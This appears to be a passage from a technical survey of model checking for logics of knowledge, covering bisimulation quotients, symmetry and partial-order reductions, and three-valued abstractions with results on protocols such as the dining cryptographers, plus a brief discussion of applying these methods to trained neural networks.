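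It always works to define an agent's abstract local state at class A as the set of classes that the agent cannot tell from A, and the environment's state as A itself. Because indistinguishability is an equivalence relation in the quotient, two classes give the same set exactly when the agent cannot tell them apart. In the six-state example, the agent has four abstract local states: one each for activations 0.1, 0.2, and 0.5, and one for both 0.9 and 1.0.

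This construction also determines which concrete local states merge. If two global states have the same local state, the agent cannot tell them apart, so it cannot tell their classes apart either. Each concrete local state l therefore belongs to a single abstract local state, the set of classes in which l occurs. Two concrete local states merge exactly when they occur in the same classes. The refinement with extra nodes already computes these groups as its final blocks of local-state nodes.

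Two local states may merge even though different actions are available in them. If that matters, the modeler can add an atom for each available action before refinement starts.

A drawback of the construction is that the environment has to store the whole class. It would be simpler to merge the environment's states and each agent's local states separately and then combine the results, as Cohen and colleagues do. To test whether this can reproduce the quotient, one can merge two of an agent's local states if they occur in the same classes, and two environment states if they occur in a common class or are connected by a chain of such pairs. The separate merges produce the quotient exactly when any two reachable global states that agree in every component after merging are bisimilar.

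The six-state example passes this test, because keeping the environment bit and clustering only 0.9 with 1.0 gives the five classes. The model N from the previous section, where p means that the private bits of agents a and b are equal, fails it if a global state consists of the two bits alone. Its quotient has two states, one with p and one without. Each value of a's bit occurs in both classes, so the test merges the two values, and it merges the values of b's bit for the same reason. All four states then agree in every component, although p is true at only two of them.

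No other choice of separate merges works either, because merging the two values of just one bit combines a state where p is true with one where p is false. But if the environment also stores the truth value of p, merging both bits gives the two-state quotient. Clustering activations merges only the agent's local states, so it may not reach the smallest model even if every merge it makes preserves all formulas.

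### Whether minimising first saves time

Computing the quotient may take more time than checking a smaller model saves. *Bisimulation Minimisation Mostly Speeds Up Probabilistic Model Checking* (Katoen, Kemna and colleagues, 2007) reviewed earlier studies by Fisler and Vardi of ordinary temporal requirements. Fisler and Vardi found that minimisation drastically reduced the number of states, but that minimising a model and then checking the quotient took significantly longer than checking the original.

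Katoen and colleagues tested Markov chains, in which transitions have probabilities and a typical requirement limits the probability of some event. Bisimilar states must then enter each class with the same probability. Three of their models show how much the results vary:

| Model | States | Classes | Time to check the original | Time to minimise and check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowds, an anonymity protocol with 15 honest members | 2,464,168 | 221 | 20.6 s | 4.2 s |
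| File sharing with 4 downloading clients | 1,048,576 | 792 | 22.0 s | 10.2 s |
| Mutual exclusion with 5 processes | 308,800 | 18,501 | 0.84 s | 3.0 s |

They attribute the contrast with Fisler and Vardi to how long checking takes. Probabilistic checking is much slower than ordinary checking, but probabilistic minimisation is only slightly slower than ordinary minimisation.

They also tried starting from coarser blocks, which distinguish states only as far as necessary to check a particular requirement. For mutual exclusion, this reduced the number of classes to 2,159 and the total time to 0.51 seconds, less than the time needed to check the original model. For a polling server with 737,280 states, ordinary bisimulation merged nothing, but the coarser version left 45 classes. Models reduced this way no longer preserve every formula.

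Later results are less favourable. Matsumoto, Watanabe and Waga (2026), in *Specification-Guided Path Shortcutting for Efficient Probabilistic Model Checking*, ran the model checker Storm with and without bisimulation minimisation on 40 requirements, and minimisation made it faster on only 14. On their largest model, which had three requirements, two run times barely changed and the third rose from 1,063 to 1,184 seconds. They think this is probably because many states in these models are not bisimilar to any other. On the Crowds protocol, where Katoen and colleagues had sped up checking by a factor of 4 to 9, run times changed by no more than 3 percent. Part of this difference may be because Matsumoto and colleagues timed entire runs of the tool, including reading the model from a file.

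Fatmi, Kiefer and colleagues (2026), in *Perturbation equivalence in labelled Markov chains*, describe merging equivalent states as a way to reduce verification time, but point out that small changes in the probabilities can separate states that were equivalent. A model without probabilities avoids this problem because bisimulation then depends only on which steps exist. In a model of knowledge, bisimulation must also match indistinguishability, which can split classes further.

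None of these experiments included knowledge operators. Once a program has listed the states, it can evaluate K φ in one pass by checking, for each local state, whether φ is true at every global state that contains it. This takes less computation than probabilistic checking, so the results of Fisler and Vardi are probably the better guide to checking a single knowledge formula. Minimisation looks more promising for checking many formulas on the same model, since the same quotient can be used for all of them.

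Many model checkers store whole sets of states in compact graphs called binary decision diagrams, rather than listing each state. Katoen and colleagues note that these diagrams mostly grow under bisimulation minimisation, so a model with fewer states can take up more memory.

A modeler who proves by hand that a simpler model is bisimilar to the original can skip refinement, and the program doesn't need to construct the original model. Al-Bataineh and van der Meyden did this for protocols based on the dining cryptographers, and checking knowledge formulas became several orders of magnitude faster.

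## Exact reductions in practice: protocols, symmetry and infinite data

A single proof can show, for a whole class of systems, that checking a smaller model gives the same results as checking the original. Such proofs exist for protocols that use random bits to hide information, systems with interchangeable agents or values, databases with infinitely many possible entries, and agents that mostly act independently.

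### Replacing a protocol with a trusted third party

The dining cryptographers sit in a circle, and each pair of neighbours tosses a coin that only they can see. Each cryptographer announces whether her two coins differ, but if she paid the bill, she announces the opposite. Each coin can be represented as a bit, and each cryptographer has a message bit that is 1 if she paid. Her announcement is then the exclusive-or of her message bit and her two coins. The exclusive-or of several bits is 1 if an odd number of them are 1. In the exclusive-or of all the announcements, every coin appears twice and cancels out, leaving the exclusive-or of the message bits, which is 1 if one of the cryptographers paid. The protocol also works for larger groups and other arrangements of shared coins.

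Al-Bataineh and van der Meyden replace the original protocol with one that has no coins. Each agent privately sends her message bit to a trusted third party, who broadcasts the exclusive-or of the bits. If the original protocol uses e coins, each state before the round leads to 2^e states after it, one for each outcome of the tosses, whereas with the third party it leads to only one.

Only the original model has variables for the coins and announcements, so the bisimulation covers the variables the two models share, which are the result of the round and the variables that existed before it. It relates each state of the smaller model to all the states of the original that differ from it only in the coins and announcements.

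The forth condition is easy to check. If an agent cannot tell two states of the original model apart, the announcements and the result are the same in both, so she cannot tell the corresponding states of the smaller model apart either.

For the back condition, suppose an agent cannot tell two states of the smaller model apart. Given any coins for one state, we need coins for the other that leave everything she sees unchanged. Her own message bit is the same in both states, and so is the exclusive-or of all the bits, so the number of other agents whose bits differ must be even. We pair these agents and, for each pair, flip every coin along a chain of shared coins that connects the two without passing through the observing agent. An agent in the middle of the chain has two flipped coins, and an agent at either end has one flipped coin and a different message bit. In both cases the two changes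 cancel out, so no announcement changes.

With three cryptographers A, B and C, every state in which B paid has a counterpart in which C paid, the coin between B and C fell the other way, and the other coins fell the same way. A sees the same thing in both states.

The argument requires such a chain. Al-Bataineh and van der Meyden state their theorem for any arrangement of shared coins, but it fails if removing one agent disconnects the others. If B and C share coins only with A, A knows all the coins and can work out both message bits from the announcements, whereas a third party would have told her only the exclusive-or. The theorem holds for a circle, because removing one agent leaves the others connected.

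The proof also works for programs that run the protocol many times between other actions, because each round extends the previous round's bisimulation. The agents have perfect recall, but the programs have a fixed length, so the models stay finite. The reduction preserves every formula built from K and the shared variables, evaluated after the program has run. The theorem does not cover temporal operators.

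Al-Bataineh and van der Meyden tested the reduction on an anonymous broadcast system proposed by David Chaum, who invented the dining cryptographers protocol. In this system, n agents use n rounds to reserve slots and another n to send one-bit messages. The table shows how long it took to check anonymity after a given number of rounds.

| Agents | Rounds | With coins | With a third party |
|---|---|---|---|
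| 3 | 5 | 335 s | 3.1 s |
| 3 | 6 | 7,350 s | 17.8 s |
| 4 | 8 | out of memory | 249 s |
| 5 | 10 | out of memory | 1,990 s |

With five agents, the original model ran out of memory after a single round. The saving also depends on the formula. For three agents, checking when an agent knows that two agents have requested the same slot took 50 seconds with coins and 16 seconds without them. This is a much smaller gain than for anonymity.

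The faster checks made it possible to confirm some less obvious facts about knowledge for up to five agents. For example, suppose an agent reserves a slot, sees that an odd number of agents requested it, and then sends a bit but sees the opposite bit come out. She then knows that at least one other agent is sending 0 and another is sending 1. The number of other senders is even and the exclusive-or of their bits is 1, so their bits cannot all be the same.

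### Interchangeable agents

In the muddy children puzzle, some of n children have mud on their foreheads. Each child sees the others' foreheads but not her own. Their father announces that at least one of them is muddy, then repeatedly asks whether anyone knows if she is muddy. If k children are muddy, they all say they don't know until round k, when the muddy ones say they do. A model of the puzzle has one initial state for each way of distributing the mud, or 2^n in all.

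For temporal formulas, most of these initial states are redundant. If children 1 and 2 exchange local states, a run in which only child 1 is muddy becomes a run in which only child 2 is muddy. So if the formula treats all children alike, it is enough to keep one initial state for each number of muddy children, or n + 1 in all.

This reduction can create false knowledge. Cohen, Dam and colleagues, in *A symmetry reduction technique for model checking temporal-epistemic logic*, point out that any fact true in all the remaining initial states becomes common knowledge at the start. Suppose we keep the state where nobody is muddy and the state where only child 2 is muddy, but delete the one where only child 1 is muddy. Before the father speaks, in the state where nobody is muddy, child 1 sees only clean foreheads, so in the full model she cannot rule out that she is muddy. The reduced model lacks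 the state for that possibility, so there she counts as knowing that she is clean.

Cohen and colleagues correct this by changing the definition of K. They borrow an idea from the philosopher David Lewis, who held that an individual in one possible world can have a counterpart in another, meaning a different individual who plays the same role there. In the reduced model, a permutation π of the agents' names determines who is whose counterpart. The formula K φ for agent i is true at a state g if the following holds for every state g′ of the reduced model and every permutation π in the chosen group of symmetries:

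If agent i cannot tell g from π⁻¹(g′), then π(φ) is true at g′.

Here π⁻¹(g′) is the state obtained from g′ by undoing the permutation, and π(φ) is φ with its agents renamed, including those in its K operators.

In the example, let g be the state where nobody is muddy, let g′ be the state where only child 2 is muddy, and let π exchange children 1 and 2. Then π⁻¹(g′) is the deleted state, where only child 1 is muddy, and child 1 cannot distinguish it from g. To evaluate "child 1 is muddy" at the deleted state, the model checker evaluates "child 2 is muddy" at g′. The result is true, so child 1 does not know at g that she is clean.

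The new definition covers every possibility, because every reachable state of the full model is a permuted version of some state in the reduced one. It also evaluates formulas correctly at each of them, because the permutations preserve the transitions and turn agent i's indistinguishability relation into agent π(i)'s. By induction, φ is true at a state exactly when π(φ) is true at the permuted state, so every formula keeps its truth value at the states that remain. To conclude that a formula is true at all the original initial states, we also need the formula to stay equivalent when the agents are renamed. A requirement that begins with "for every child" satisfies this automatically.

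The reduced model can be smaller than the bisimulation quotient. The state where only child 1 is muddy and the state where only child 2 is muddy are not bisimilar, since child 1 is muddy in only one of them. This is consistent with the result that no smaller model preserves every formula, because that result assumes the ordinary definition of K, whereas here the permutations supply the information that the deleted states contained. A model checker that applied the ordinary definition to the reduced model would return wrong verdicts.

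A program can find symmetries without building the transition relation. It only has to check that the agents being exchanged choose their actions and update their local states by the same rules, and that the initial states are symmetric too. Any permutation of the muddy children passes this test, but the dining cryptographers allow only rotations, because each of them shares coins with particular neighbours. Rotations are still enough to discard every initial state except those where the first cryptographer paid or nobody did.

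### Interchangeable values

Values can be interchangeable too. Security protocols often use nonces, which are random numbers used only to be recognised later. Renaming all the nonces consistently doesn't change anything that matters.

Cohen, Dam and colleagues show in *A data symmetry reduction technique for temporal-epistemic logic* that false knowledge appears here as well. In their example, a sender transmits a bit to a receiver over an unreliable line. Both have a variable for the bit, and before the first message the receiver's variable may have either value. If we use the symmetry between 0 and 1 to keep only the initial states in which the sender's bit is 1, the two variables agree exactly when the receiver's is 1. The receiver therefore knows whether they agree before any message has arrived, which it does not know in the full model.

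Here the remedy is simpler, and no formula has to change. Two local states count as indistinguishable if some renaming of values turns one into the other. Renaming values does not move the agents, and the method requires that it not change the atoms either. States that differ only by a renaming are therefore bisimilar in the ordinary sense, and the new relation restores exactly the links that the bisimulation quotient would have.

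A program can recognise this kind of symmetry from the text of the model. The symmetry holds if the text never names a particular value from the domain, so that agents can only copy such values and test whether they are equal. The model checker counts two local states as indistinguishable if the same variables are equal to one another in both states and all variables outside the domain have the same values, so it doesn't have to try every renaming.

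The following table gives results for both kinds of symmetry. Needham–Schroeder is an authentication protocol in which each agent starts with a nonce.

| System | Size before | Size after | Time before | Time after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muddy children, 15 children | 32,768 initial states | 16 initial states | 2,602 s | 17 s |
| Dining cryptographers, 13 agents | 344,064 states | 49,152 states | 35 s | 16 s |
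| Dining cryptographers, 14 agents | 737,280 states | 98,304 states | 302 s | 9 s |
| Needham–Schroeder, 5 agents | 651,600 states | 905 states | 7,716 s | 9 s |
| Needham–Schroeder, 6 agents | not finished | 12,256 states | over 24 hours | 24 s |

The figures for 14 cryptographers probably overstate the benefit. The number of states fell by a factor of 7.5, about the same as for 13 cryptographers, but the time fell by a factor of more than 30. The model checker uses binary decision diagrams, whose size depends on regularities in the model as well as on the number of states. Without the reduction, checking the model with 11 cryptographers took less time than checking the one with 10.

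The results for Needham–Schroeder have a clearer explanation. With N agents and one intruder, there are N + 1 nonces, which can be renamed in (N + 1)! ways. For five agents there are 720 renamings, and the number of states fell by exactly that factor.

### Agents with infinitely many possible values

The nonces came from a finite set, but many systems store values from an infinite one, such as order numbers or strings of any length. *Verification of Agent-Based Artifact Systems* studies business software in which several agents create and update shared records. Each agent's local state is a database, and formulas can quantify over the values in it. For example, one can require that, for every order of parts, the manufacturer knows that the order belongs to some customer's purchase order. No algorithm can check all such formulas on all such systems, because the databases can simulate the tape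 of a Turing machine.

A finite model exists if the system is bounded and uniform. The system is bounded if, for some number b, no reachable state contains more than b different values. A bounded system may still have infinitely many states, since the values can keep changing.

A system is uniform if its behaviour depends only on the pattern its values form, apart from a finite set C of constants. Suppose an action leads from state s to state t, and a renaming gives different values different names but leaves the constants unchanged. In a uniform system, the action with renamed parameters leads from the renamed s to the renamed t. If an agent cannot distinguish two states, it must also be unable to distinguish them after the same renaming is applied to both.

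If a system is both bounded and uniform, a finite set of values is enough to check a formula φ, provided that the set includes C and contains at least

2b + |C| + max(v, N)

values. Here |C| is the number of constants, which include all values in the initial state, and v is the number of variables in φ. To obtain N, take for each agent the largest number of parameters in any of its actions, and add these numbers up. The finite model can simply be the original system restricted to the chosen values, and φ is true in one exactly when it is true in the other.

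The term 2b accounts for the two states in each step that the proof compares, since each state has up to b values. The constants keep their own names. The last term provides names for the action parameters, or for values that φ still refers to after they have left the database. Once a value has disappeared and no variable refers to it, its name can be reused for a new value.

For example, suppose a register starts empty and holds at most one number, which a customer can overwrite with any number. Then b = 1, there are no constants, and N = 1. Three numbers are enough to check every formula with one variable, although the original register has infinitely many possible contents.

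A counter shows why the system must be uniform. It holds one number, so it is bounded with b = 1, and it adds 1 at every step. A two-state model that alternates between 1 and 0 matches the counter if we compare only the patterns in consecutive states, since each number is followed by a different one. But the counter satisfies the formula "whatever number is here now will never return", and the two-state model does not. The counter is not uniform, because it can go from 1 to 2 but not from 1 to 5. In a uniform system that can go from 1 to 2, the number 1 can return at the next step, because swapping 1 and 2 gives a step from 2 to 1.

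A modeler can guarantee both conditions while writing the program. The system is always uniform if first-order formulas specify each action's preconditions and postconditions on the database, because such formulas can test only whether values are equal, appear in a given table, or match a named constant. To make the system bounded, the modeler can add a condition to each action that the next state contains at most b values. Running the same program on the finite set of values then produces the finite model.

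*Verification of Agent-Based Artifact Systems* applies this method to a customer, a manufacturer and a supplier. A manual check of the finite model confirmed that the manufacturer knows that every order of parts matches a purchase order, and that the supplier never learns the customer's budget. The paper gives no running times, so it doesn't show how large a system the method can handle in practice. In the worst case, checking the finite model takes memory exponential in the size of its description.

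### Steps that no observer notices

When agents act independently, a model contains many paths that differ only in the order of unrelated actions. If ten agents each take one private step, there are 10! = 3,628,800 possible orders. Together these pass through 2^10 = 1,024 states, but each order passes through only 11. Partial-order reduction explores only some of the orders.

Lomuscio and Penczek (2015), in *Model Checking Temporal Epistemic Logic*, describe a version that preserves knowledge. Two actions are independent if no agent takes part in both. Let J be the set of agents whose knowledge the formula mentions. At each state, the search may follow a single action and ignore the other available ones if these conditions hold:

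- The action changes no atom and no local state of an agent in J.
- No action that depends on the chosen one can occur before it.
- Every cycle in the reduced model contains a state at which the search follows all available actions, so that no action is postponed forever.

The reduction does not preserve the next-step operators AX and EX. Suppose steps a and b are independent, and the search keeps only the order with b first. The formula "some next step is a, and some step after that is b" may be true in the full model and false in the reduced one.

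Formulas without next-step operators keep their truth values because the two models are related by a weaker kind of bisimulation, called J-stuttering bisimulation, which matches paths block by block rather than step by step. For every path from one of two related states, there must be a path from the other such that both can be cut into finite blocks, with every state in a block related to every state in the corresponding block. Related states must agree on the atoms and on the local states of the agents in J. Corresponding blocks may differ in length, so one path may have extra steps that change neither the atoms nor these local states. These steps do not affect the truth of formulas built with "always", "eventually" and "until", because those operators do not depend on the number of steps.

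The reduction also preserves the knowledge operator K for agents in J. Suppose the relation links a state s of the full model to a state s′ of the reduced one, and an agent in J cannot tell s from t. Since t is reachable, matching a path to t gives a reachable state t′ of the reduced model related to t. The agent has the same local state in s′, s, t and t′, so it cannot tell s′ from t′. This proves the forth condition for knowledge, and the back condition follows by the same reasoning. The argument fails for an agent outside J, since that agent's local state may differ between t and t′.

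Lomuscio and Penczek report a large reduction for a system in which n trains share a tunnel. The formula requires that whenever the first train is in the tunnel, it knows that no other train is there. The reduced model has 3 + 4(n − 1) states, while the full model's size is more than 2^(n+1). For ten trains, that is 39 states against more than 2,048.

The saving was negligible for the dining cryptographers and for a protocol that keeps computer caches consistent. It was substantial for linear-time formulas, which describe one path at a time. For these formulas, the search may follow several actions at a state without following all of them, so it has more opportunities to skip actions. The saving therefore depends on the kind of formula and on how independently the agents act.

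### What a trained network lacks

All these proofs rely on structure that a person put into the model's description. The coins were separate variables, so one could remove them and show that nothing else changed. The children followed identical rules, and the database programs used values only in ways that renaming would not affect. In each case, someone could establish the symmetry, bound or independence from the description before exploring any states.

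A trained network does have a known program, since its weights determine exactly how each activation vector leads to the next. If the rules of the environment are also known, so is the whole transition relation. But the network's variables have no stated meaning, so the weights don't identify which activations carry the facts a formula is about and which play the role of the coins. One fact may be spread over many activations, and each activation may affect all the later ones.

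A network with 100 activations never has more than 100 different values in its state, so it is bounded in the sense used for databases. This bound is of little use because the network is not uniform. It adds and multiplies its activations, so replacing 0.2 with 0.7 everywhere will generally change what it does next. Computer arithmetic makes the number of states finite, but 100 numbers of 32 bits each still allow 2^3200 combinations.

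Symmetry between agents is more promising. If several agents run copies of the same network in an environment where they are interchangeable, the method for the muddy children applies without any analysis of the weights. Within a single network, some architectures impose exact symmetries, but training on symmetric data alone does not guarantee them. Reordering the hidden units together with their weights does not change the network's behaviour, but it only gives another description of the same network and does not show that two of its states are equivalent.

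For most networks, then, a clustering of activations must start as a guess, and some of its clusters may well violate the back condition.

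## Merging states without a bisimulation: which claims still carry over

A clustering that violates the back condition can still show that an agent knows something, but in general it cannot show that the agent doesn't. Merging never removes states that the agent considers possible, so anything the agent knows after the merge, it also knew before. But merging can add such states, which may make the agent appear not to know something that it does know.

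### Merging agent by agent

The agent-by-agent quotient of Cohen and colleagues is a form of existential abstraction, a technique that computer scientists first used for systems without agents. It is called existential because a class has an arrow whenever some member has one. Cohen and colleagues merge each agent's actions as well as its local states. The abstract agent can take an abstract action in an abstract local state if some member of the action is available in some member of the state, and it can make every change of local state that some member can make.

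The result is again an interpreted system, so an ordinary model checker can read it. The modeler simplifies each agent's description without having to list the concrete states.

Because we simplify each agent's changes separately, the abstract model may reach combinations of local states that never occur in the concrete one. Suppose two agents each have a counter that goes from 0 to 1 to 2 and then stays there, and the counters always move together. If we merge 0 and 1 for the second agent only, its counter can stay in the merged state for any number of steps before it moves to 2. The abstract model can therefore reach a state where the first counter is at 2 and the second is not. When the first agent's counter is at 2, the agent knows in the concrete model that the other counter is also at 2, but it doesn't know this in the abstract model, even though we merged none of its local states.

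### Why universal formulas carry over

A universal formula negates only atoms and is otherwise built from "and", "or", K, and operators that cover all paths, such as AX, AG and AF ("on every path, eventually"). K p and AG K p are universal, but ¬K p and EX ¬K p are not. The preservation theorem of Cohen and colleagues states that a universal formula true in the abstract model is also true in the concrete one.

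The proof uses only the "forth" half of the bisimulation conditions, which every such merge satisfies. The abstract state that contains s, written [s], is reachable whenever s is, because the abstract model keeps every transition.

The rest of the proof follows the induction for bisimilar states, but only in the direction from [s] to s. Atoms and negated atoms have the same truth value at s and [s] because the abstract model keeps only atoms on which merged states agree. By the forth condition, if K φ or AX φ holds at [s], it also holds at s. The other temporal operators transfer in the same direction because every concrete path has a corresponding abstract path.

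The argument fails for ¬K φ. If ¬K φ is true at [s], then φ is false at some abstract state that the agent cannot distinguish from [s]. But that state may be in the same cluster as [s] only because of another member of the cluster, or it may contain no reachable concrete state, as with the counters. In either case, the agent may still know φ at s.

Zhou, Sun and Liu (2011), in *Abstraction for model checking multi-agent systems*, merge global states instead of local ones and choose the classes automatically from the formula. Their abstraction also preserves universal formulas. Both results hold only if the abstract model includes everything the concrete system can do, and a model built from sampled runs may not.

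### Two merges of the six states

In the six-state example, merging activations 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 combines s1, s2 and s3 into one state. The merged state shares its cluster with s4, where p is false, so K p is false at the merged state. This is correct for s3, but the agent knows p at s1 and s2.

Merging only 0.1 with 0.2, and 0.9 with 1.0, still preserves the truth values of K p and K ¬p at every state. But at s2, which leads only to itself, AG K p is true and EX ¬K p is false. Both values change when s2 is merged with s1, because the merged state has an arrow to s3, where the agent doesn't know p.

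The table compares the verdicts at s1 and s2 with those at their merged state. The last formula is the one about never forgetting p.

| Formula | s1 | s2 | 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 merged | Only 0.1 and 0.2 merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K p | true | true | false | true |
| AG K p | false | true | false | false |
| EX ¬K p | true | false | true | true |
| AG (K p → AX K p) | false | true | true | false |

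The first two formulas are universal. They come out true only once after a merge, and that result is correct for both states. The last formula is neither universal nor the negation of a universal formula, because "if K p" is the same as "¬K p or". A merge can make it wrongly true or wrongly false. Merging three activations makes the agent appear never to know p, and so to have nothing to forget, which makes the formula true even for s1, where the agent does forget. Merging two makes it false even for s2, where the agent never forgets.

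### What follows from each verdict

If a formula is the negation of a universal one, we can apply the theorem to the universal formula. This gives the following rules for formulas whose atoms all survive the merge:

| Kind of formula | Examples | If true in the abstract model | If false in the abstract model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atoms with "not", "and", "or" | p, ¬p | true in the concrete model | false in the concrete model |
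| Universal | K p, AG K p | true in the concrete model | nothing follows |
| Negation of a universal formula | ¬K p, EX ¬K p | nothing follows | false in the concrete model |
| Mixed | AG ¬K p, AG (K p → AX K p) | nothing follows in general | nothing follows in general |

Many security requirements are mixed. For instance, AG ¬K p can express that an eavesdropper never learns the secret p. The merge may discard the information from which the eavesdropper could work out p, so this formula can be true in the abstract model even though the original system leaks p.

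The merged model can also reveal a leak. If K p is true at some abstract state, the eavesdropper knows p at every reachable concrete state that the abstract state contains. Finding one such concrete state confirms the leak.

The parts of a mixed formula can sometimes be checked separately. In the dining cryptographers problem, an abstract model can show that a cryptographer knows one of the others paid, but showing that she doesn't know which one requires further argument.

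### A card game and a protocol

Cohen and colleagues use a card game between players A and B to show how much a merge can save. Each player receives 9 cards from a deck of 10 red and 10 black cards. In each round, both players play a card at random. Red beats black, and between two cards of the same colour the higher number wins. The player who wins more rounds wins the game.

The formula to check is that if B holds only red cards, she knows that she will win and that A knows this too. It is true because A then has at most one red card, and can infer from that hand that B has at least seven, at most one of which can lose.

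The concrete model has about 3 × 10^18 reachable states, too many for a model checker even with binary decision diagrams. The abstract model merges states by ignoring the numbers on the cards and the players' memory of earlier moves. In it, either player may win the round when both play the same colour. The formula is still true in the abstract model, so by the theorem it is also true in the concrete model.

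Cohen and colleagues put the number of abstract states at about 5 million, a reduction by a factor of 5 × 10^11. The number must be smaller, because their definitions give the players and the score keeper only 55 abstract local states each, which allows at most 55³ = 166,375 combinations. They report no running times.

The same merge also fails to preserve the true formula that if B holds only red cards, she will at some point know that she has won. In the real game, B knows this at the end because she remembers the moves. In the abstract model, she has no memory and her hand is empty at the end, so she cannot tell a game she won from one she lost. Checking this formula requires a different merge.

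The other example extends the protocol for sending one bit over an unreliable line to values from any set. The requirement is that once the acknowledgement arrives, the sender knows that the receiver knows the value is d. If we merge all values other than d, only two values remain, and the abstract model is the one-bit protocol. This works for every d, so a single check proves the requirement for any set of values. If we also merged d with the other values, the model would lose the atom "the value is d" and the theorem would no longer apply.

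In these examples, a person chose what to merge. Francesco Russo, one of Cohen's colleagues, later wrote two tools that build such merged models automatically. One merges values of a variable, and the other replaces a group of variables with a single variable with fewer values.

### Adding the verdict "unknown"

With only two truth values, K p has to be false at the state that combines s1, s2 and s3, even though the merge has left the matter open. A three-valued model can give the verdict "unknown" instead. A common approach is to keep two versions of each relation:

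- Class A has a may link to class B if some member of A has a link to some member of B.
- Class A has a must link to class B if every member of A has a link to some member of B.

A must link is therefore one that satisfies the back condition. K φ is true at A if φ is true at every class to which A has a may link, false if φ is false at some class to which A has a must link, and unknown otherwise. AX φ works the same way, with transitions as the links.

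Both definite verdicts, "true" and "false", now carry over to the concrete model. For "true", the reason is the same as in the preservation theorem. For "false", suppose φ is false at B and A has a must link to B. Then each member of A has a link to some member of B, where φ is false by the induction hypothesis, so K φ is false at each member of A. Negation only swaps true and false, so definite verdicts on claims of ignorance also carry over.

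When 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 are merged, the merged state has a may link to s4 because the agent cannot tell s3 from s4. It has no must link to s4 because the agent can tell s1 and s2 from s4, so K p is unknown. When only 0.1 and 0.2 are merged, K p is true at the merged state, but AG K p and EX ¬K p are unknown because s1 and s2 lead to different classes.

The must links for knowledge are hard to find. To establish one, we have to show that for every member of A, some reachable member of B has the same local state. This requires information about which concrete states are reachable, and we merged states to avoid computing that.

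Belardinelli and Lomuscio, in *A Three-value Abstraction Technique for the Verification of Epistemic Properties*, derive the links from the abstract local states alone. Each abstract local state is a set of concrete ones, and these sets may overlap. A smaller set represents more information. Two global states have a may link for an agent if, in some reachable global state, the agent's local state is a subset of its local state in each of the two. A must link leads from one global state to another if the agent's local state in the first is a subset of its local state in the second.

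"True" and "false" both provably carry over for formulas with individual, common and distributed knowledge but no temporal operators. The proof assumes that the abstraction is admissible, which means that any concrete state covered by an abstract state can reach any other concrete state covered by the same abstract state.

This assumption is needed to rule out some merges that give wrong results. If the sets do not overlap, may links and must links are the same, and "unknown" can arise only from atoms. With 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 merged, K p would then be false at the merged state, which is wrong for s1 and s2. The assumption rules out this merge because s2 never leads to s1, and more generally it rules out merging an early state with a later one from which the system cannot return. Belardinelli and Lomuscio conjecture that most cases of interest satisfy the assumption, but say that this needs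 further study.

Lomuscio and Michaliszyn (2015), in *Verifying Multi-Agent Systems by Model Checking Three-valued Abstractions*, avoid must links for knowledge. In their logic, K φ is false at a state only if φ is false there. They explain that with the ordinary rule, "false" would not carry over to the concrete model. Their language includes temporal operators and claims about what groups of agents may be able to bring about.

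However, the logic can never prove that an agent is ignorant of something true. At s3, p is true and the agent doesn't know it, yet K p has the value unknown there even before any states are merged. The logic therefore cannot prove anonymity, which requires such ignorance, though it can still prove that an agent knows something.

Lomuscio and Michaliszyn illustrate the method with a sender that transmits 32 bits to a receiver. The concrete model has about 10^19 states. An abstract model with four states is enough to show that the sender and the channel may be able to ensure that the receiver eventually knows a given bit. A two-state model is enough to show that the channel can block the acknowledgement forever, but not whether the sender and the channel can get the whole message acknowledged. Determining that requires a model with only 2^32 − 1 fewer states than the original, a negligible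 reduction from 10^19.

Lomuscio and Michaliszyn's *Verification of Multi-Agent Systems via Predicate Abstraction against ATLK Specifications* turns the approach into a tool for agents with unbounded integer variables. The tool collects conditions such as "counter ≤ 0" from the program and the formula, and merges local states that satisfy the same conditions. A constraint solver then computes which abstract transitions exist.

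They tested the tool on two systems with infinitely many states. In the first, two trains share a number of tunnels, and one formula is that a train knows it may never leave its starting position. In the second, a sender transmits several integers, and the formula is that a receiver that has finished knows the sender has finished too. The tool confirmed these formulas in every case.

| System | Abstract states | Time to build the abstract model | Time to check it |
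|---|---|---|---|
| 5 tunnels | 1,152 | 13 s | 0.23 s |
| 10 tunnels | 123,904 | 1,477 s | 0.9 s |
| 10 integers | 4,032 | 57.2 s | 0.21 s |
| 20 integers | 4,192,256 | 5,903 s | 3.7 s |

Building the model takes almost all the time. The tool could not determine whether the transmission of integers ever finishes, because it merges all positive values of an integer into one state and so cannot prove from the model that counting down ever reaches zero.

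### Splitting states after a false alarm

When a merge is too coarse to determine whether a formula holds, we can split some of the merged states and try again. Counterexample-guided refinement uses each failed check to decide which states to split.

*Verification of agent knowledge in dynamic access control policies* (Koleini, Ritter and Ryan, 2013) applies it to a system for reviewing conference papers. Everyone on the programme committee can see how many papers each reviewer has. They can also see which papers these are, except for papers they wrote themselves. An author on the committee can therefore find out who is reviewing her paper by looking for a reviewer who has more papers than she can see.

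For a universal formula, the method has four steps:

1. Hide all variables that the formula does not mention. States that differ only in hidden variables merge.
2. Check the formula in the abstract model. If it is true, it is also true in the concrete model, and the procedure stops.
3. If it is false, take the counterexample from the model checker and look for a matching one in the concrete model. If there is one, the formula really is false.
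4. If there is none, find the point where the match fails, restore hidden variables that separate the states merged there, and return to step 2.

The procedure must end because there are only finitely many variables to restore. In the worst case, it ends with the original model.

Suppose we check AG K p at s2 with 0.1 and 0.2 merged. The abstract counterexample goes from the merged state to s3, and from there to s4, which the agent cannot tell from s3. In the concrete model, s2 leads only to itself, so the counterexample fails at its first step. The merged state's arrow to s3 came from s1. Once we separate s1 from s2, AG K p is true at s2.

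Counterexamples for knowledge formulas are more complicated than those for purely temporal ones. To show that the agent doesn't know p, we need a state that the agent cannot distinguish from the present one and where p is false. We also need a path to that state from some initial state, because K ranges only over reachable states. The counterexample is therefore generally a tree, and checking its branches separately is not enough.

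Koleini and colleagues give an example with the formula "whenever p is true, either the agent knows p or q stays true forever". Refuting it requires a single state where p is true, the agent doesn't know p, and q later becomes false. One merged state in their abstract model appears to meet these conditions because it combines a concrete state where the agent doesn't know p with another after which q becomes false. Each branch of this counterexample matches something in the concrete model, but the whole tree does not. Their algorithm detects this by working backwards along each branch and checking whether the branches share a concrete state where they meet.

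Refinement cut the time to check one formula from 6,546 seconds on the original model to 174 seconds. The formula states that once all papers have reviewers, the author always knows who is reviewing her paper. Refinement took 12 rounds of splitting, and the decision diagrams for the largest abstract model used 98 of the original 180 variables.

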